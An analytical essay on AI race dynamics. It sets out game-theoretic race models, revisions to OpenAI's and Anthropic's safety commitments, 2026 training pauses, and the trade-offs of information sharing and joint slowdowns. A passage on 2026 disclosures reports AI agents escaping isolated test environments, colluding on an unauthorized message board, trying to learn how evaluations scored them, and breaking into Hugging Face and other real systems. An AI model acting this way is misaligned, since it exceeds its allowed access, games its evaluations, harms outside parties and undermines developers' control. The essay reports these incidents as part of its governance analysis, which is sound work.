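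Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it dangerous. Supporters favor racing because they expect superintelligence to give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. But a nuclear-armed rival that understood this would have reason to attack the project's data centers before the project was finished. America could avoid that danger if its rival didn't know what superintelligence could do, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. America could also try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win the race, but then America might lose.

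The military advantage would also have to appear very suddenly, since otherwise other countries could keep up. Katzke and Futerman point out that people are most likely to lose control of an AI when progress is sudden. And if America did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have more power than a democracy could easily check. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to victory. If America had an even chance of finishing first, a 90% chance of avoiding war, and an 80% chance of getting past each of the other two barriers, its chance of a victory worth having would be only about 29%.

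This argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to bring complete military dominance. It has less force against someone who wants America to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy. It also applies less directly to a company, since a two-month lead for OpenAI over Anthropic is unlikely to start a war.

The strongest reply from those who favor racing is that the other side will race anyway. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But they don't think any opponent is certain to, and they argue that a country's own choices affect what its opponent does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum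 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, America could provoke a race that Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks is unavoidable.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues also gives some support for racing. The leader's safety is d/e, so a leader that widens its lead, d, from 0.1 to 0.3 can have three times as much safety. Going faster might then reduce the risk, as long as the leader doesn't cut precautions to do so and later uses its lead to take more of them.

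The same formula gives a developer in second place a reason to slow down. If enmity is 0.5 and that developer narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2. To leave the world safer than it was, the second developer would have to overtake the leader and build a lead of more than 0.3. That would be hard when the leading American companies are so close together.

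## What developers have done when a rival seemed close

In the race models, a developer takes fewer precautions as its rival gets closer. AI companies have said publicly what they would do in that position, and some have revised those statements as competition increased. Their conduct is harder to interpret, because a company can stop one training run while starting another.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

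In April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI said in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

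In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if one of two teams joins the other, there is no race and the risk falls to zero. This makes a promise to join a rival attractive.

OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the promise. It cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists the principles that now guide the company, does not include the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, which it could do while still competing with those efforts.

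There is no public record of OpenAI using the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, according to Reuters, approached Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic. He declined. The board said it had dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it, and it did not say that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

The wording also makes the clause easy to avoid. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious. And when companies are a few months apart, if a rival has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, OpenAI probably has about the same chance, so it isn't clear that the rival will get there first. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Greg Brockman believes, the clause would be obsolete.

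### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a different promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models above some level of capability. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic scaled up faster than it could follow the safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic allowed that it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly.

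The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from its security standard for the third safety level, and activated that level the same month. Anthropic said the dangers at that level didn't warrant such protection. That may be right, but because Anthropic can change a standard just before it has to meet it, the policy binds the company less tightly than the original wording suggests.

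Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise to pause alone. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

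Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The results of a laboratory trial were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at later levels. The research organization RAND says that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

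Those are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met its highest standards alone, but weaker reasons to drop its promise to pause, which was meant for exactly the case in which safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet. But it gave up the promise because it expected a situation in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones carry on, and it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

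Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
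| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's table, but it follows from the other rows and describes the situation people fear most. The second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that Anthropic can't assess.

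Anthropic kept these commitments in version 3.1, in April. According to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), that update also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic was always free to pause, and the 2023 promise was valuable because it removed the freedom to continue. The company has since made small unilateral promises again, such as waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

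### What critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some say that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

His question matters because other companies did copy the policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 version, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such documents. This is good evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", but it was mostly paperwork, tests and moderately expensive safeguards that spread. A pause would have cost much more, and Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before anyone could see whether a rival would match it.

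The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the most prominent attack, a statement published on November 18, 2026, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

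The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all agree on what Anthropic should have done. They do agree that its conduct doesn't match its warnings. Anthropic's usual defense, that the race would be worse without it, is weaker for the February decision. A company that stays in the race because it is more careful than its rivals needs a way to prove that it is, and a promise that required sacrifice was one of the few available.

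### When every company has an exception for rivals

The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

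Google DeepMind put the point more loosely in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some of its safeguards for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It published a third version that September. OpenAI's framework may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but on September 1 OpenAI was still rating models under the existing thresholds.

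Each exception looks reasonable when only one company has it, but when several do, the most careless developer can set the standard for everyone. For example, if four developers with safeguards at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 all had OpenAI's clause, and a fifth developer's safeguards were at 0.3, each of the four could drop to just above 0.3.

Careful developers can also weaken their safeguards because they misjudge each other. Suppose two developers both have safeguards at 0.8, and each is willing to lower its own to 0.05 above the other's. If both judge correctly, neither moves. But if each thinks the other's safeguards are a quarter weaker than they are, the first sees 0.6 and cuts to 0.65. The second then sees about 0.49 and cuts to 0.54, and the cuts continue until both are close to 0.2. If each underestimates the other by only a tenth, they still fall to about 0.5. OpenAI's requirement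 to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore the most important part of its clause, and Google DeepMind's wording has no equivalent.

The condition about overall risk works well for some dangers and badly for others. If one company has already released a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a second model with the same knowledge and no safeguards adds little danger. But every system that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger, so small increases in risk add up, as the thefts do when Glover's bandits take a village's food one bean at a time. Suppose a careless developer's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of four careful developers lets its own risk rise from 1% to 4% in response. Each adds only about two percentage points to the total, which it could call small, but together they raise the total from 23% to 32%.

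OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause and has announced none. The clause may still affect decisions, since staff who argue for an expensive safeguard know the company has already agreed in principle that a rival's carelessness can justify going without it.

### Models held back and training paused

Developers have also held back when they could have gone ahead. The table compares the main cases.

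| What the developer did | How long it lasted | Main cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 | About nine months | Little | Two Brown University graduates published a copy within six months |
| Anthropic withheld its first Claude model in 2022 | More than half a year | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models in summer 2026 | Two weeks, with other work stopped for longer | "Great cost and delays" to research | Anthropic took steps to pause training over its own models' actions |
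| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 | 11 days | Not disclosed | No leading rival announced a matching pause |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November 2026 | At least six weeks | Two or three days' delay to dangerous capabilities, by Lifland's estimate | No matching delay by early December |

Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models step by step. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude and held it back for more testing, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back delayed the race by at most a few months, and Anthropic lost a large commercial opportunity by doing so.

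Limiting who can use a model has spread more easily than stopping training. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI later similarly limited access to Astra's strongest hacking functions. A company that limits access can still charge selected customers and use the model itself, so it gives up much less than it would if it stopped training.

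OpenAI's summer pause was more demanding. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. As of August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Ten days later, it began training a significantly more powerful model than Astra.

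The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. With a fixed budget, OpenAI can do about a sixth less of that work, so after 12 weeks it will have lost as much work as in a two-week stoppage. The loss will keep growing for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring.

Astra also tested one of OpenAI's written rules. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical,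 and released it two days later.

This is compatible with the rule, because OpenAI had by then specified the safeguards. But OpenAI also decided what counted as adequate, and the whole process took less than four weeks. The rule slowed OpenAI down even though it had strong rivals, but it didn't make OpenAI wait for anyone else to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

In September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this led to the company's second training pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, in environments cut off from the internet.

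OpenAI paused twice in one summer and stayed at the frontier, which contradicts the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. But each pause followed a specific failure and ended once OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. Both were also much shorter than the few months that usually separate the American companies. There is no recorded example of a developer stopping for long enough to lose its place, so we can't tell from the record whether one would.

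### After the calls of September 2026

The companies talked to each other more after their leaders called for a slower pace. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a plan for the two companies to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Bad relations between them may have contributed. *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) argues that their deep split has itself driven the race.

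Cooperation also carries a legal risk that acting alone doesn't. By September 20 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under American antitrust law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) says in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from promising to match a rival's pause.

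Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of one company following another. Anthropic committed to them in September, and Amodei confirms that it has since begun working with them. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in mid-November. The evaluators' access differs between the two companies, and neither arrangement requires a slowdown. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

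New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's lobbying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If OpenAI feared mainly that less careful rivals would overtake it, it should have welcomed a rule that bound them too. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but fear of rivals alone doesn't easily explain opposition to audits in several states.

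### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists building a dangerous technology because they feared someone worse would build it first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one.

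The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but it was mistaken for most of the project. Germany decided in the first half of 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that August, and most of its spending came later. In November 1944, Allied investigators following the troops into Europe found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

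Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. By his own account, published four decades later, he asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left that December. He is often described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after the surrender and dropped two on Japan in August.

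Rotblat recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and others feared for their careers. So the project began because of the German threat but continued for other reasons. AI companies have similar reasons to carry on, as well as investors who expect a return. A developer that says it builds only because of its rivals might therefore keep building if they stopped.

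The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in two ways. The Allies knew almost nothing about the German program, while AI companies sell their models to the public, so they can measure how close their rivals are. They are more likely to misjudge how careless a rival is, or how determined China is to race. The war with Japan also gave the American government another motive to finish the bomb.

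The danger was different too. People feared a German bomb because of who would use it, whereas AGI might escape the control of even a well-meaning developer. The Los Alamos physicists did consider one way their own device might kill everyone, by setting off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this wouldn't happen, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for AGI.

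The Manhattan Project had no rule for what to do if its rival dropped out, whereas Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The Allies got clear evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb only by capturing German scientists' papers.

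## Whether sharing information makes a race safer

Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him when discussing how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. Knowledge about a rival can also drive a race, because a developer that learns its rival is just behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead.

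AI developers could tell one another how advanced their models are, how they make them safe, what has gone wrong, and how dangerous they think their systems are. Each kind of information affects a race differently, and a company can share some kinds while keeping others secret.

### How far ahead each developer is

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams give up safety for speed. The earlier results assumed that every team knows how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the average risk of catastrophe with two teams. As before, µ is the range of possible capabilities, so capability matters more when µ is high.

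| | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. In the top row, if an ignorant team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005 on average. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut only adds a 1% risk of catastrophe. The team loses 0.005 on average from that risk, which cancels the gain, so it has no reason to make the cut.

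A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it reasons that the danger it adds to its own AI will probably never matter and that cutting precautions is its best chance of winning. Stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. In the top row, each team's safety is two thirds of its capability, so a team with capability 0.3 chooses safety of 0.2 and a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.6.

When both capabilities are public, the risk depends only on the gap between the teams, because a leader can be careful only if it is far ahead. Publishing capabilities therefore lowers the risk in the top row and raises it in the bottom one. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak, when secrecy is most dangerous, falls faster than the chance that they are close, when openness is most dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk is about 1% if capabilities are secret and 10% if they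 are public.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies that sell their models and compare them on the same tests can't return to that state, and can only choose how much to reveal about their systems.

### When the better team can lose

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is unrealistic for a new technology, because research involves luck. In their version, a team whose score is g higher than its rival's wins with probability

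1/(1 + exp(−mg))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss, and if m is very large, the higher score is almost certain to win. Two teams that know they are exactly level choose a safety of 2/(me), where e is their enmity, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5, this gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by two level teams |
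|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.1 |

In the original model, evenly matched teams drop all their precautions, because the slightest cut in precautions wins the race. When m is 4, they keep all their precautions, because a small cut barely improves their chances of winning.

When luck plays a large enough part in who wins, openness can therefore make a race safer rather than more dangerous. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, publishing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. At an m of 6, a team with a score lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. They also find that teams that don't know their own capability are always at least as safe as teams that know it privately, so that part of the original result still holds.

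They illustrate both dangers with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America built its own quickly. By 1961 America had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed how advanced the Soviet satellite program really was. The Americans hurried and launched their own satellite four months later.

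The missile race also shows that information has to be believable. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", which frightened the Americans into building more. But both cases are only illustrations, and the missile race was dangerous mainly because it could have led to war, a risk the model leaves out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. AI companies can now predict fairly well how much they will gain from extra computing power, so openness about capabilities is probably less reassuring than it was a few years ago. But a company a few months behind can still release a competing product, so a small lead is less decisive than it looks. In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of their work, they warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

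### Seeing a rival speed up or stop

In both models, teams choose their level of safety only once, but real developers can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is great enough, the firms can keep each other to a safe pace, because each knows the other would respond if it sped up.

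Secrecy weakens this restraint. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months before release. By racing in secret, it gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their progress. They assume that a hidden system causes no danger until its release. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so secret racing is probably more dangerous than they assume.

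*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that stop for good. If each firm would take too long to learn that its rival had stopped, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. Learning sooner prevents this but gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be reckless and never stop, both race until disaster, even if neither is reckless.

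Openness can also make other agreements easier to reach. Bova and colleagues find that companies are often more willing to pledge part of their future profits to good causes once they know one another's capabilities.

### How to make models safe

Publishing a safety method makes it easier for every developer to be careful, but it may not make the race safer. A developer can use the method either to make the same system safer or to build a more capable one at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this using a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. Economists call the second response risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has seat belts. Competition strengthens this response, because a developer that doesn't use the method to move faster may lose to one that does.

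Suppose a developer can release a modest model worth 0.8, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or a stronger one worth 1, with a 30% risk. Allowing for the risk, the modest model is worth about 0.78 and the stronger one 0.7, so the developer releases the modest one. Then a rival publishes a method that halves the stronger model's risk to 15%. The stronger model is now worth 0.85, so the developer switches to it, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 15%. The method would have to cut the stronger model's risk below 2% to make the world safer.

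If the modest model is worth only 0.6 because a rival would take most of its customers, the developer would already have chosen the stronger model, and the same method would halve the risk. A shared method therefore reliably helps when developers are already building the most capable models they can, or when the method makes even those models safer than the ones they would otherwise have released. Small improvements help least when developers have been holding back out of caution.

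Modeling Cooperation thinks that competition could cancel the whole benefit of a safety method, but that a rise in risk is highly unlikely in practice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are more worried about rival states that deploy risky technologies before learning how to use them safely.

Frontier AI companies sometimes hold back, which means that safer methods can let them build more capable models. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra made the model safer, but they also allowed the company to release it.

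A leader could instead trade its knowledge for a concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### What has gone wrong

When a developer warns that its model is dangerous, defenders learn what to fix, but rivals also learn that such a model exists. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws the model had found, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

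In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish that proof. A rival then speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is probably well advanced. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival chases them, so they keep quiet more often. The laboratories with the most important warnings may therefore be the least willing to share them.

In the model, if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk even though they sometimes make the rival speed up. This is because the laboratory would stay silent if it expected a warning to do more harm than good. Rewards for reporting can undermine this benefit. Over a wide range in the model, doubling what laboratories gain from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival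 speeds up four times as often. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce the rival's response to each public warning.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a channel of roughly this kind. In March 2025 it announced that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member that reports a dangerous capability may still reveal its own progress, but to fewer rivals than if it had warned the public. Outsiders can't see how candid the members are with one another, and no Chinese developer signed.

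The main disclosures of 2026 were public. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

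Reports like these are especially useful to rivals because companies test their models in similar ways. A developer that reads about a supposedly isolated test with a working internet connection can check its own tests for the same fault. The reports also show that the agents can break into real systems, but they are less likely than the Mythos announcement to make rivals try to catch up, because losing control of a model makes it less appealing. Governments have begun to share some of this information too. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September towards an incident hotline with China.

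### How dangerous each developer thinks its system is

Developers that share their risk estimates can correct for the unilateralist's curse by noticing when they are more optimistic than everyone else. But one developer's honest estimate can also give another a reason to build. In the first worked example, a developer that estimates its rival's risk at 25% should build only if the rival is more than 75% likely to build. If the rival then admits that its own risk is 40%, that threshold falls to 43%.

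The admission has the opposite effect if the danger comes from a method that both developers use. The first developer should then also raise its estimate of its own risk. If it concludes that the two systems are equally dangerous, it gains nothing by building first. A percentage alone is therefore less useful than an explanation of where the danger comes from.

Companies can also test each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests they had run on each other's models that summer, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but refused up to 70% of the questions in one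 test of whether models make things up.

Because the models were already on sale, each company could learn about the other's safety from these tests without learning much about who was ahead. But the tests covered finished models, so they revealed little about what either company was training. The 2026 plan for a second exchange, which fell through at the contract stage, did not fill that gap.

Embedded evaluators can look further inside a company. Amodei wants them to assess its training methods as well as its completed models. The table compares the arrangements Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November.

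| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | METR's staff have access like that of employees | Each works within an agreed scope |
| What they may publish | METR writes its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; the others have more limited rights | Each publishes independently |
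| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR's access at Anthropic is stronger on paper than OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI's agreed scope can leave out whatever the company prefers not to show. But OpenAI's arrangement includes four organizations, which may notice different problems. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them without revealing either's secrets to the other.

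Redactions are harder to judge. They can stop a safety report from helping rivals build more capable models, which Ding's model implies is desirable. But the company decides what to redact, and readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph described a training technique or a failure.

### Learning that a rival is careful, or that it is close

Information about a rival could calm a race by showing that the rival takes precautions, or heat it by showing that it is close. The model of Armstrong and colleagues can compare the two effects. Suppose that two developers have an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, and that each wrongly believes the other's precautions work only half as well as they do. The average risk is:

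| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubts the other's precautions | 26% | 33% |
| Each knows that the other's precautions work | 19% | 23% |

If the developers reveal only how close they are, the risk rises from 26% to 33%. If they reveal everything, it falls to 23%, because the added trust more than makes up for the closer competition. But this depends on how suspicious they were to begin with. If each had discounted the other's precautions by only a quarter, the risk would have started at 22%, and revealing everything would have raised it slightly. The effects of trust and competition cancel out at a discount of about a third.

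The risk is lowest when each developer knows that its rival is careful but doesn't know how close that rival is to AGI. An embedded evaluator could help by publishing its safety findings and withholding details of capability. Developers that want to keep to a joint pace would also need to know that their rivals weren't speeding up.

Sharing information doesn't help if the rival really is careless, because it would confirm the suspicion. Players in the online race game tended to match a rival's unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to do this, but greater visibility reduces that pressure only if at least one player is behaving safely.

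Among real companies, there is stronger evidence that news of progress speeds up a race than that news of caution slows it down. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. No leading developer has announced that it slowed down because a rival showed it was being careful. That may partly be because good evidence of a rival's care has been scarce, and the embedded evaluators have only just started work.

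Anthropic's promise to delay until its safeguards match those of careful competitors depends on such evidence. Anthropic needs it for every close competitor, but the evaluators inside OpenAI can supply it only for OpenAI.

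## Whether a joint slowdown can be agreed, checked and kept

Embedded evaluators can tell a developer whether its rivals are careful. For a joint slowdown, developers must also be free to make an agreement, able to check that it is being kept, and worse off if they break it.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that an agreement to improve these products more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

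Stan reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* treat the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs say this proves the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't claim that the companies' safety worries are fake.

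The case may fail, because none of the executives said how much his company would slow down, and a court may conclude only that four people had similar opinions. That vagueness also made their statements less useful for safety. A pledge to delay a particular model by three months would reassure rivals much more, but it would also be much better evidence for a plaintiff.

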